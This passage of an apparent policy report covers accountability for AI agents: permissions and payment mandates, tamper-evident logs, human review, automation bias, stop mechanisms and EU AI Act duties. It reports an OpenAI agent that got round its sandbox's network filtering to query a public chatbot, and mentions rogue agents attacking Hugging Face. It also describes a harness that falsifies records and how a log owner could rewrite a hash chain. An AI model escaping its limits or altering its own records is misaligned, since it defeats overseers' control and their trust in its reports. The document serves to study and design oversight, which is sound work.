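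Short expiry times would probably have prevented the server purchase made under the outdated limit. If the purchasing agent's permission had expired every hour, the agent would have needed a new one before closing the deal, and the permission system would have issued one with the corrected limit.

#### A click is not a grant

Agents often ask for confirmation in their own chat window, and a company may treat the click as proof that a person approved the action. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes an invented firm that claims a person approves every external email. Under the firm's policy, before the agent emails an attachment, a person must approve a grant on the authorisation server naming the recipient and the attachment. The agent emails an attachment to a press address after someone clicks "confirm" in its chat window. The mail system records the delivery, but the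 authorisation server's complete log contains no matching grant.

This one email disproves the firm's claim under its own policy, even if the employee meant to send it. The agent's interface wrote the only record of the approval, and an agent that can write such records can falsify them. Kasselman and colleagues therefore require agents to tie any such confirmation to a grant from the server. Even a proper grant leaves it unclear what the employee understood when she approved it.

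### Signed mandates for payments

Payments need stronger evidence because a customer may later deny having authorised a purchase. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses mandates, which are signed statements of what an agent may buy. According to Nishant Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards association, a mandate changes from open to closed during a purchase. Daniel's open mandate might allow one return flight to Oslo on certain dates for up to €400. When the agent finds a suitable flight for €362, the closed mandate authorises that amount for that order.

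A hash ties the closed mandate to the order. It is a short code of fixed length computed from the order's data, and even a tiny change to the data produces a completely different code. If the airline later produced an order for €390, that order's hash would not match the one in the mandate.

Daniel does not have to be present for the final step. AP2 version 0.2 supports "Human Not Present" payments, in which the agent buys something within limits that the user set in advance. Daniel approves the limits, and the agent chooses the flight. If the agent picks a flight at 5 a.m. with two changes, the mandate can prove that he allowed a flight at that price, but not that he would have wanted this one.

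An agent can also use copies of a mandate more than once. If two instances of the booking agent present the same mandate to two airlines at once, each airline may see a valid permission to sell one flight. *Provable Authority* cites work by Lan and colleagues that adds single-use checks to AP2 to prevent this.

AP2 is not yet a finished standard. Google has donated it to the FIDO Alliance, where a working group chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa is using it as a starting point for payment specifications. OpenAI and Stripe have a separate protocol for agents' purchases, and Visa has one for identifying agents to shops.

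### Hash chains and Merkle trees

Tokens and mandates expire, so investigators depend on the logs. A hash chain makes later changes to a log detectable. For each new entry, the software computes:

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *e*ᵢ)

Here *e*ᵢ is the new entry, *h*ᵢ₋₁ is the hash stored with the previous entry, ‖ joins the two, and *H* is the hash function. Suppose entry 1 records that the server issued the second token, entry 2 that the booking agent ordered a flight for €362, and entry 3 that the airline confirmed it. If someone later changes €362 to €262, entry 2 no longer matches *h*₂. Replacing *h*₂ breaks the match with *h*₃, because the software computed *h*₃ from the original *h*₂. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces the technique to Haber and Stornetta, who used linked hashes to prove when documents existed.

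Anyone who controls the whole log can get round this by changing an entry and recomputing every hash after it, which leaves the chain consistent. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a system of this kind, says that people can detect such a rewrite only if somebody has kept a recent hash elsewhere. If the travel company sends its latest hash every hour to an outside timestamping service, a public log or a blockchain, it can secretly rewrite only the entries added since it last sent a hash. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) warns that outsiders still have to trust an operator that controls its own log, even if nobody can normally delete entries from it.

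A hash chain is slow to check when an auditor cares about only one entry. To confirm entry 400,000 in a log of a million, the auditor needs the contents of all 600,000 later entries and has to recompute their hashes to reach the latest one.

A Merkle tree shortens the proof by combining hashes in pairs. With four entries, A, B, C and D, the software hashes each entry, then combines the hashes of A and B into one hash and those of C and D into another. It then combines those two into a top hash, which the company gives to an outsider. To prove that C is in the log, the company supplies C, the hash of D and the combined hash of A and B. The auditor recomputes the top hash from these and compares it with the outsider's copy.

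Doubling the number of entries in the log adds only one hash to the proof. Since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, about 20 hashes are enough to prove that an entry is in a log of a million. At 32 bytes each, they take up 640 bytes. The company can prove that Daniel's booking is in the log without showing the auditor any other customer's booking. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, uses Merkle trees to protect billions of certificates, according to *Right to History* (2026).

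### Why the recorder should be outside the agent's reach

A hash chain can be intact even if some entries were false when written, like those in the Hugging Face transcripts, or some events were never logged. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by altering the harness, the software that runs an agent, calls its tools and writes its log. The altered harness left out the model's reply in 14 runs and invented a sentence in another 14. All 28 false records passed the hash-chain check.

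Records can also be incomplete without any intent to deceive. SWE-agent, a widely used harness for coding agents, accepts only one tool call at a time. When a model sends several together, SWE-agent rejects them and logs neither the calls nor the rejection. In 19 of 28 runs with one company's model, the unmodified software left the model's rejected replies out of the saved records. The researchers also examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that ran the agent.

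Careful reading is a poor way to detect tampering without a second record for comparison. When Dai and colleagues changed one detail in each of 115 records, one AI reader flagged 49 per cent of the altered copies and 5 per cent of the originals. Another flagged 85 per cent of the altered copies, but also 42 per cent of the originals. Panels of three people, deciding by majority, flagged 37 per cent of the altered copies.

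The researchers had much better results when they kept a separate ledger, outside the harness, of what passed between the harness and the model and which programs the agent ran. They compared this ledger with the agent's log to find entries that had been left out or made up. In a test with rules fixed in advance, the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. However, the researchers ran the agents in their own sandbox, where an agent could not easily act without the ledger recording it.

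Zhao gives a short proof that a second record is necessary. In one case, an agent sends two emails, both with permission. In another, it also sends a third without permission and leaves it out of the log. The log is identical in both cases, so nobody who reads only the log can tell whether every email had permission. Signatures and hash chains don't help, because there is no entry for the third email to check.

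Proving a breach takes less evidence than proving compliance. One unauthorised email is enough to show that the agent broke the rule, as long as the log of permissions is complete. To show that the agent always kept the rule, the company needs an independent record that would show any breach. A mail gateway can provide this for email if every message must pass through it. For Daniel's trip, the payment system could record each charge and the airline could record each booking.

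A second record is less useful if the agent shares its account with a person. In another part of Zhao's example, the gateway shows four emails and the agent's signed log shows three. The fourth might have come from the agent or from a person using the same account.

The second record also has to contain the right details. The IETF draft's minimum log entry includes the agent, the user, the action requested, the decision and the time, but Zhao points out that it omits details such as an email's recipient. A log of Daniel's booking that met the minimum could show that the agent had permission to buy a ticket without showing the destination or price.

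### Objections

Privacy is the most serious objection to identifying agents. If Daniel's agents use one identifier for him at the airline, the pharmacy and a divorce lawyer's office, anyone who combines the logs can follow much of his life. Employees have similar worries about logs at work. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) cites research showing that record-keeping for accountability can raise fears of surveillance and provoke resistance.

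Companies can reduce the risk by disclosing less. Daniel's authorisation server can give each service a different code for him, so two services cannot match their records by code alone. Kasselman and colleagues want tokens to reveal only what each service needs, and they want services to log a token's identifier or hash instead of the whole token. Prasad and colleagues' proposal has options to show a service the full chain of agents, part of it, or only the current actor.

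aiAuthZ also encrypts the sensitive contents of each entry and later erases them, but keeps their hashes so that the chain still verifies. This protects long or unpredictable contents better than short ones. If the erased item was a price, someone could hash every plausible price and see which one matches, unless the software had mixed in a secret random value before hashing. Whoever runs the authorisation server can still see which agents acted for Daniel and when, so the law has to limit what that company may do with the information.

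Storing detailed logs for years, routing every payment through a gateway and investigating mismatches cost much more than the cryptography. Computing a hash takes very little time, and *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) aims to add less than a millisecond per event. The other costs can overrun badly, as they did with the US trading audit trail, so it makes sense to keep the fullest records for agents that can move money or change important data. An Infosecurity Magazine opinion article would also require less of an agent that only summarises public documents.

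Requiring agents to identify themselves could also shut people out. A student who writes her own shopping agent may be unable to get a credential that large shops accept, and the companies that issue credentials could favour their own customers. Chan and colleagues thought IDs were most justified where agents can have large effects, such as making payments or contacting people. A shop could let unidentified agents browse and ask for credentials only at the checkout. The IETF draft also describes a way for developers to publish an agent's details at a web address without registering with each service beforehand. This would let the student's agent in, but a web address does not prove who she is. A checkout rule would also miss an agent that logs in through its user's browser and looks like a person.

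Incompatible standards may be a bigger practical obstacle. If the booking agent's token is in a format the airline's system cannot read, the link to Daniel is lost, however secure the token is. *AIP* (2026) lists seven properties that an agent identity system needs, finds no existing system with more than four, and proposes another format. Kasselman and colleagues argue for combining established standards instead, which seems more likely to work because many companies already run OAuth servers. Their approach still depends on competing payment and technology companies accepting one another's tokens.

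The last objection is that a technical permission may have no legal force. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that current protocols can establish that an agent had technical authorisation, but not who is legally responsible for the agent or whether anyone validly granted the authority. It proposes a legal registry to connect agents to legal persons. Suppose Daniel books trips for his employer, whose rules require a director's approval for bookings above €5,000. An administrator has mistakenly given Daniel's account a limit of €50,000. His agent books a conference hotel for €20,000 with a valid token, and every log is accurate and intact. The logs prove that the system allowed the booking, but a court may still have to decide whether the booking binds the company.

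*Provable Authority* proposes checking each transaction against the organisation's official record of who may approve what, which would reduce such mistakes. The check would have stopped the hotel booking if the record contained the €5,000 rule. Someone would still have to keep the record correct, and the administrator who mistyped Daniel's limit could make the same mistake there.

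## Human review and named owners inside organisations

A valid permission doesn't stop an agent from making a bad decision, so many organisations also require a person to approve its work. Approval puts a person's name in the record beside the agent's action, but it gives the organisation control only if that person has time to check the work and can reject it. Most of the evidence on whether this happens comes from software development, where companies adopted agents early.

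### Review at a company that doubled its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to the company's code, which a colleague normally reviews before it merges into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 802 developers at the company and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

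Average output rose from 21.2 pull requests per active developer per month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. To estimate how much of this came from AI, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after they began using it, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose use of AI had not changed. Their main estimate is that AI had raised output by 46 per cent by April 2026. Developers chose when to start using the tools and how heavily to use them, so the true effect could be quite different.

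The number of pull requests at the company grew 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had, on average, about twice as many to review.

| Share of pull requests that received | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

For every 1,000 pull requests before the change, there were about 3,100 afterwards. On these percentages, the number with a written human comment rose from 390 to about 650, so people did more substantive reviewing in total. But the number that no person reviewed rose from 110 to about 990. About half of all pull requests were approved without comment, both before and after. For these, the log shows who approved the code but not whether they read it.

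The share of pull requests that merged fell only slightly, from 91 to 85 per cent. The merge rate is weak evidence of quality, because a reviewer who approves everything also produces a high one. The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell a little. This is better evidence because reverts happen after merging, but somebody has to notice a fault before it can be reverted. The share also fell even though each developer's reverts grew 1.4-fold with AI use, because all their pull requests grew 1.8-fold.

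The researchers also found that, in the two weeks after an AI-written change merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the code than to open a new feature. Together, these results make a sudden collapse in quality unlikely. They do not rule out undiscovered security holes or code that is slowly becoming harder to maintain.

AI-written changes drew about 9 per cent more human comments than comparable changes and took about 20 per cent longer to merge after the first human review. The overload therefore caused delay as well as thinner checking.

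The company adopted AI enthusiastically and set no limit on AI spending, so its experience may be extreme, but there are similar signs in open-source software. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, found that leading open-source AI projects were producing more code with fewer human review comments per line. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79 per cent of merged open-source pull requests that people had written with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. Contributors who owned little of a project's code got such changes approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did.

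### Approving, auto-approving and interrupting

Coding agents can also ask permission before each action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97 per cent of these requests. A perfect reviewer would approve the same share if 97 per cent of the requests were safe and useful, so the figure alone does not show carelessness. However, users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval. They may find it easier to judge a whole plan than a single command, though they may also reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach.

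Many users avoid permission requests. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. About 62 per cent of users have switched the checks off at some point or told the agent to stop asking about commands.

People supervise AI agents differently as they gain experience, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an earlier analysis of millions of interactions. People who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times let it run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary.

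That interpretation is reasonable, but the interruptions are weak evidence of oversight. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32 per cent of cases), and in another 17 per cent because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. A user who often steers an agent towards better code might still miss a command that deletes a database.

### Testing whether people notice

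People who work with a generally reliable machine tend to accept its suggestions and check less carefully for mistakes. Psychologists call this automation bias. Researchers can measure it only if they know which suggestions are wrong.

Anthropic ran such an experiment before replacing most permission requests with an automated check by default. It hired 1,053 testers through a research company, and they knew they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, Anthropic changed the text of one permission request to a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. The automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

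The size of the gap is persuasive, but the testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so they may have been less careful than usual. Part of the decline over a session may also be because people who click quickly were more likely to reach 50 requests. Anthropic had an interest in the result because it was about to change its product. It also did not report how many safe commands the automated check would have blocked in the experiment, which matters because users will switch off a check that blocks too much.

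Specialists show the same bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans with suggestions that appeared to come from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified 79.7 per cent of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. The most experienced did better, at 82.3 and 45.5 per cent, but still misclassified more than half of the scans when the suggestion was wrong.

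Companies may find it harder to maintain the expertise needed to review agents' work. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026), in which developers learned a new programming library. Using AI impaired their understanding of the library and their ability to read and debug code. People who learn a library with AI may later have to review code that an agent writes with it.

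### The run of 20 September 2026

Even an alert reviewer may fail to stop an agent. On 20 September 2026, two months after the Hugging Face attack, an OpenAI agent in a training run had to find information about a person from clues in a blog post. Its search tool covered only a stored collection of web pages. *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* (2026) reports that when the tool returned irrelevant results, the agent wrote code to query other search engines. When that failed, it found a gap in the network's filtering that let it reach a public chatbot, and it sent the chatbot at least 20 queries.

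OpenAI published its account five days later. According to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI AI agent breaches internet-free sandbox, sends 20 web queries*, a human reviewer acknowledged an alert on Slack within three minutes. The run should have stopped automatically but did not, and more than two hours passed before someone stopped it by hand. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) gives the total as two and a half hours.

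California gives a similar account in the lawsuit it filed against OpenAI on 16 November. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that the state alleges that OpenAI detected the behaviour within minutes, but that the run continued for another two hours before people intervened. No court has tested the state's claims, but OpenAI's own account largely supports them on the timing.

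The reviewer responded well within the 30 minutes that OpenAI's August measures allowed for ruling out a false alarm, yet the run went on for at least two hours. In its safety case, the argument for why the training was safe, OpenAI had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. Monitoring did detect the agent, but this did not stop the run.

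OpenAI then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models, its second such pause since the Hugging Face attack (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*). It said it would not resume training the model involved.

### Blame and control

It would be unfair to blame the reviewer if they lacked the authority or the tools to stop the run, but it would be easy, because they had seen the alert and their name was on the Slack message. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this pattern a moral crumple zone in a 2019 paper. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator may absorb the blame, which protects the system and the organisation behind it.

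One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, for which the operators took much of the blame. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room suggested that it had closed, because the light showed only that the system had sent the command to close it. Another example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, so the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude, which they rarely practised. In both cases the operators made mistakes, but they were working in conditions that other people had designed.

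Jarmak proposes the opposite rule, that organisations should assign responsibility only where control exists. In ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?*, Donna Wilczek of the software company Basware similarly argues that an executive who approves an agent's role is responsible for the role's design, while an employee who reviews one exception is responsible only for the decision they can actually make.

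An organisation could try to exploit this rule by building a system that nobody controls and then claiming that nobody is responsible. But whoever decided to deploy the system without a way to stop it had control over that decision. The rule therefore moves responsibility up to the people who set the agent's permissions, the size of the reviewers' queue and the launch date.

Jarmak also distinguishes an effective approval step from one that is only advisory. With an advisory step, the agent can still act after a reviewer records a rejection. An organisation can test for this by having a reviewer reject a harmless action and checking whether it happens anyway. If it does, the reviewer has no control over that action and should not be held responsible for it.

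### Named owners

The simplest way to put this rule into practice is to name an owner for every agent. ITPro's interviewees want the owner to have the authority to change the agent's work or suspend it. An inventory of agents lets others find the owner quickly. For the purchasing agent that bought the servers, the inventory entry might name the head of procurement as owner, list the agent's tools and $10,000 limit, and say how to suspend it and who may do so at night.

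Without a common policy, these limits depend heavily on individual workers. In a survey of software developers, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that the autonomy given to agents varied much more between developers than between types of work. Fifty-three per cent gave agents a lot of autonomy in testing, and 39 per cent did so even in security and compliance.

There is a little evidence that responsibility changes how people check. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who saw themselves as accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. But a person can be listed in a register without feeling accountable, and nobody seems to have tested whether naming an owner reduces harm from AI agents. There is even less evidence for inventories. Surveys show a clear need, since many companies can't tell their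 agents' actions from their employees', but any benefit is so far only plausible.

#### The UK's Senior Managers Regime

Banking offers a precedent for named responsibility. After the 2008 financial crisis, UK regulators found it hard to hold senior bankers to account because decisions had passed through many committees. Regulators introduced the Senior Managers Regime for banks in March 2016 and later extended it to insurers and most other financial firms. They must approve a firm's most senior managers. Each of these managers has a written statement of responsibilities, and banks and other larger firms must also keep a map showing how the responsibilities fit together.

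A regulator can act against a senior manager under the regime's duty of responsibility if it shows that the firm broke a rule, that the manager was responsible for the relevant part of the business at the time, and that the manager did not take the steps a person in that position could reasonably have taken to prevent the breach. An earlier version of the law would have made managers prove that they had taken reasonable steps, but Parliament dropped that requirement.

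The case closest to AI agents involves the bank TSB. In April 2018 it moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system, and many customers could not use them properly afterwards. A supplier was responsible for the faulty software and the migration. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to make sure that TSB supervised the supplier adequately. A manager who deploys a provider's agent could be in much the same position.

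The regime avoids a crumple zone by giving responsibility to people with power and judging them by what they could reasonably have done. Regulators can also fine managers and ban them from the industry. An ordinary company can copy the statements and the map, but its internal register carries no such penalties. The company can also misuse the idea by naming a junior manager with no budget and no authority to delay a launch.

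The regime's effects are hard to measure. In a 2020 evaluation by the Prudential Regulation Authority, most respondents thought the regime had improved behaviour, but they worked for regulated firms. There have been few cases against individuals, which could mean that the regime deters misconduct or that regulators rarely enforce it.

### Using reviewers' time well

Reviewers can't check everything, so an organisation has to choose what they look at. ITPro's interviewees would choose by risk and by how easily an action can be reversed, as Reid and colleagues do. For example, an agent that handles invoices could settle small differences itself and send unusual ones to a person along with the supporting records. A change to a supplier's bank details could require a separate check outside the agent's control.

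Anthropic's data suggest that this could greatly reduce the load. In a sample of almost a million actions by its customers' agents, only about 0.8 per cent appeared to be irreversible. At that rate, an agent that took 600 actions an hour would need human approval about five times an hour, which one person could manage. However, an AI model classified the actions, and nearly half of them came from software engineering, where people can undo much of the work. A series of reversible actions can also add up to something irreversible, as when an agent copies a customer list into a document and then makes the document public.

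A limit on each reviewer's load would protect the attention that remains. Suppose a reviewer may handle at most 40 payments a day, and the agents submit 60. Without the limit, she would probably approve all 60 and look less carefully at each, and nobody would notice. With it, 20 payments wait until the next day, and managers can see that they need another reviewer or fewer requests. Anthropic's experiment and the study by He and colleagues, who recommend planning review capacity and setting targets for the depth of review, provide good evidence of the problem. No comparable evidence shows that a particular limit works or where to set it.

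#### Planted errors

An organisation can test its reviewers by slipping a wrong but harmless proposal into their queue. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends this, provided the system blocks the test action before it has any effect. It also suggests recording how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal. One of ITPro's interviewees would treat a 99 per cent approval rate as a sign of rubber-stamping. This is a useful warning, but a perfect reviewer would also approve 99 per cent of proposals if only one in a hundred were wrong. Planted errors can help an organisation distinguish a careful reviewer from one who approves proposals without checking them.

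The test must include a reasonable number of planted errors to give a reliable score. If a team catches 16 of 20, its score is 80 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be from 56 to 94 per cent. The planted errors must also resemble real ones. A team that spots an invoice for a million pounds may still miss one for £1,480 that should have been £1,840.

Planting errors might also make reviewers more alert, because people often miss things they rarely see. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searched images for a target, somewhat like luggage screeners. They missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. There is solid evidence for using planted errors to measure reviewers' performance, but it is unproven whether they help reviewers of AI agents catch more real mistakes.

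#### Asking people to explain the work

Bodkin and colleagues propose a more demanding test for AI companies, called a comprehension audit. An independent auditor would choose a piece of research or engineering, and the people responsible for it would have to explain it without help from AI. Between them, they would need to thoroughly understand its design and what its code does, and be familiar with its main results. They would not have to explain why the AI model behaves as it does beyond what the industry generally knows. If they failed, they would have to stop developing the work, and hold any release that depends on it, until they had fixed the problem. Repeated failures would suspend the whole unit's permission to release anything.

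Asking reviewers to explain a few large pieces of work they approved would catch those who approve work without understanding it, which can't be detected from a log. It would also take less effort than reviewing everything. But the check happens after the work is done, so it would not stop an agent in the middle of a dangerous action, and reviewers who are good at explaining might pass with a shallow understanding. No published trial shows whether it improves safety.

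### Stopping agents

Reviewers and owners need a working way to stop an agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 widely used agents, found that 20 documented a way to pause or stop the agent. Users of five agents could not easily intervene between assigning a task and its completion. *The Law of Stop* (2026) examined recorded AI incidents and found that someone stopped the system in 32 per cent of those involving agents, compared with 18 per cent of those involving non-agent tools. Few of the incidents involved agents, so the comparison is only a rough guide.

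*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* recommends measuring separately how long staff take to acknowledge an alert and how long they take to gain competent control. On 20 September, acknowledgement took three minutes and gaining competent control took more than two hours, so measuring only acknowledgement would have made the response look excellent.

Time limits can make stopping the default. For example, a system could pause an agent 15 minutes after a serious alert unless an authorised person has given a reason to continue. Acknowledging the alert should not cancel the countdown, because it shows only that someone has seen the message. A false alarm could interrupt a long and expensive job, and a sudden stop can do damage if an agent is halfway through moving a database, so engineers need to decide in advance where it can safely pause. The incidents at Knight Capital and OpenAI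 support stopping before diagnosing, but they are individual cases, and no trial has compared different time limits.

A stop must also reach any sub-agents, which are agents doing part of the first agent's task on its behalf. Suppose a company stops its purchasing agent after it has handed work to two others. One stops, but the other is waiting for a supplier's reply and never gets the stop message. Jarmak describes a method for passing work between agents that would also cover this case. Each task has a number, which every agent attaches to its requests. When the company stops the task, the number changes from 7 to 8, and the payment system refuses any request that still carries a 7. The second sub-agent may keep running, but it cannot spend money. The method follows from sound engineering and is easy to test, but it protects only systems that check the number, so a supplier's website that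 doesn't check it would still accept the sub-agent's order.

### Guidance from Singapore and Australia

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority brought many of these procedures together in its voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026. It asks organisations to limit an agent's powers before deployment, make people meaningfully accountable for it, apply technical controls throughout its life, and inform and train its users. It recommends human approval for high-stakes and irreversible actions and warns about automation bias. Organisations should therefore make approval requests easy to understand and regularly check whether the oversight works.

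In their report for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues start with who has the power to apply each control. They say an organisation should establish who governs the agents before it chooses any controls. They also identify risks that no existing organisation is in a position to deal with. Singapore's framework covers systems of several agents and the division of duties between a deployer and its suppliers, but it is mainly a guide to what one organisation should do.

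In the server purchase, under Singapore's approach, the buyer would probably have required approval for a binding $16,000 order, and the manager who had corrected the limit could have refused it. This would have been the quickest remedy, and it is the better starting point for most companies. Under Reid and colleagues' approach, the buyer would have learned that its stop button stopped only its own agent, and that it needed an agreement with the broker and the supplier on how to cancel an order. Both documents rely mostly on expert judgement, and neither reports a trial of its recommendations as a whole.

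## The EU AI Act's rules on logs and human oversight

The guidance from Singapore and Australia is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act will make logs and human oversight compulsory for AI systems it classes as high-risk. The Act entered into force in August 2024, but these duties have not yet begun because the EU postponed them in July 2026 through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, contains the current text.

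### Which systems are high-risk

A system can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. It may be a product, or a safety component of one, that EU law already requires an outside body to assess, as it does for many medical devices. Or its provider may intend it for a use listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas including employment, education, policing and essential services such as credit. According to AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, the duties begin on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and on 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027.

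Annex III lists specific uses, which do not include buying servers or booking flights, so the Act would not require logs for most of the agents described so far. The Act also leaves out research and testing before a system goes on the market, apart from tests in real-world conditions, so the logging duty would probably not have applied to OpenAI's tests in July. *You're Only Liable Twice*, a 2025 post on the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge, says that the Act encourages voluntary codes for other systems and that businesses are paying more attention to keeping full records for them anyway.

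The duties do not apply to systems already on the market before a cut-off date unless their design later changes significantly. An agent whose provider keeps replacing the underlying model may soon lose this exemption, depending on which changes count as significant.

Classification depends on a system's intended purpose, which is the use the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. This test is hard to apply to a general-purpose agent that can do almost any office work. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat such an agent as high-risk if the provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. A provider whose advertisements show the agent ranking job applicants would not avoid this classification by forbidding use in recruitment in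 its terms of service.

Some systems listed in Annex III can be exempt from the high-risk category, for example if they perform only a narrow procedural task or prepare material for a human assessment. In recruitment, converting CVs into a standard file format could qualify, but scoring them would not. A system that profiles people can never be exempt. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) warns that the exemption may be narrower than many providers expect. A provider cannot avoid the high-risk category just by adding a human reviewer.

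Under the draft guidelines, the European Commission would classify several AI systems as one system if together they materially influence a decision about a person, including agents that coordinate through linked actions. A company could not avoid the rules by dividing a hiring decision among five agents with minor tasks. Horion, a lawyer quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, calls this a particularly helpful signal.

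### The duties, from provider to deployer

Different duties apply as a system passes from the company that builds it to the company that uses it:

| Article | Who must act | What they must do | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build in automatic recording of events | The system's lifetime |
| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can oversee and stop it | While the system is in use |
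| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control | At least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Keep the logs under its control | At least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Assign oversight to competent people with authority | While it uses the system |
| 25 | Provider and its suppliers | Agree in writing on information, access and assistance | No period stated |

#### Recording events

Article 12 sets out the purposes of logs but specifies very little about their contents. Logs must help people spot risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system after its sale and during use. The Act sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. These logs must record when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match and who verified the result.

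The provider of a recruitment agent must work out for itself which events are relevant. Article 12 does not mention accurate clocks, shared identifiers or tamper-evident records. The EU's trading rules are far more specific, for example about clocks. Article 15 requires protection against outsiders who tamper with a high-risk system, but it does not mention an operator that rewrites its own log.

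#### Oversight by design

Under Article 14, people must be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the design must let them understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to override or reverse its output and stop the system safely with a stop button or a similar procedure. The provider can build these measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to take.

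The Act requires human approval only for remote biometric identification, where two people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. This rule has exceptions for police and border authorities. But an approval step that the agent can ignore, of the kind Jarmak describes, would be hard to reconcile with Article 14.

#### The deployer's people

The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, suspend it if there is reason to think it presents a risk, and report serious incidents.

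Articles 14 and 26 explicitly cover the knowledge, authority and means needed for control. They cover time only implicitly, by requiring oversight to be effective. A recruiter might be well trained and have full authority to reject a shortlist, yet receive 400 a day. The deployer would have met most of the written requirements, but a regulator would have to decide whether her oversight was effective.

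#### Keeping the logs

Providers and deployers must each keep the logs they control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other laws set a different period. Data protection law may require them to delete some of the contents sooner. Banks and other financial institutions keep these logs with the records that financial law already requires.

The words "under their control" affect who must keep an agent's logs. If the provider runs the agent on its own servers and the deployer cannot download the log, only the provider has a log to keep. A national authority can demand access to the provider's logs if it gives reasons.

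Six months is a short time to keep logs that an investigation may need, compared with three years for the US trading audit trail. The AI Act requires providers to keep technical documentation for ten years after a system goes on the market, so an authority may be able to read how an agent was designed long after the logs of what it did have been deleted.

### A recruitment agent that calls a screening agent

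Suppose a retailer receives 5,000 applications for a trainee scheme in 2028. It uses a recruitment agent from a hiring-software provider. The agent sends each CV and the job criteria to another company's screening agent, which returns a score out of 100. The recruitment agent puts the 60 highest scorers on a shortlist, and a recruiter at the retailer decides which of them to interview. On 3 March, an applicant called Leila scores 41 and does not make the shortlist.

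Annex III covers both filtering applications and evaluating candidates, so the recruitment agent is high-risk. The retailer is its deployer. If the screening company sells its agent for use in hiring, that agent is high-risk too, and the screening company has its own duties as a provider. The records would probably be as follows:

| Event | Likely holder of the record | Does the Act require a record? |
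|---|---|---|
| Leila's application arrives | Provider or retailer | Probably, to monitor the system |
| Recruitment agent sends her CV for screening | Provider | Not by name, but probably, to monitor the system |
| Screening agent works out the score | Screening company | Relevant events, if this agent is itself high-risk; otherwise the contract decides |
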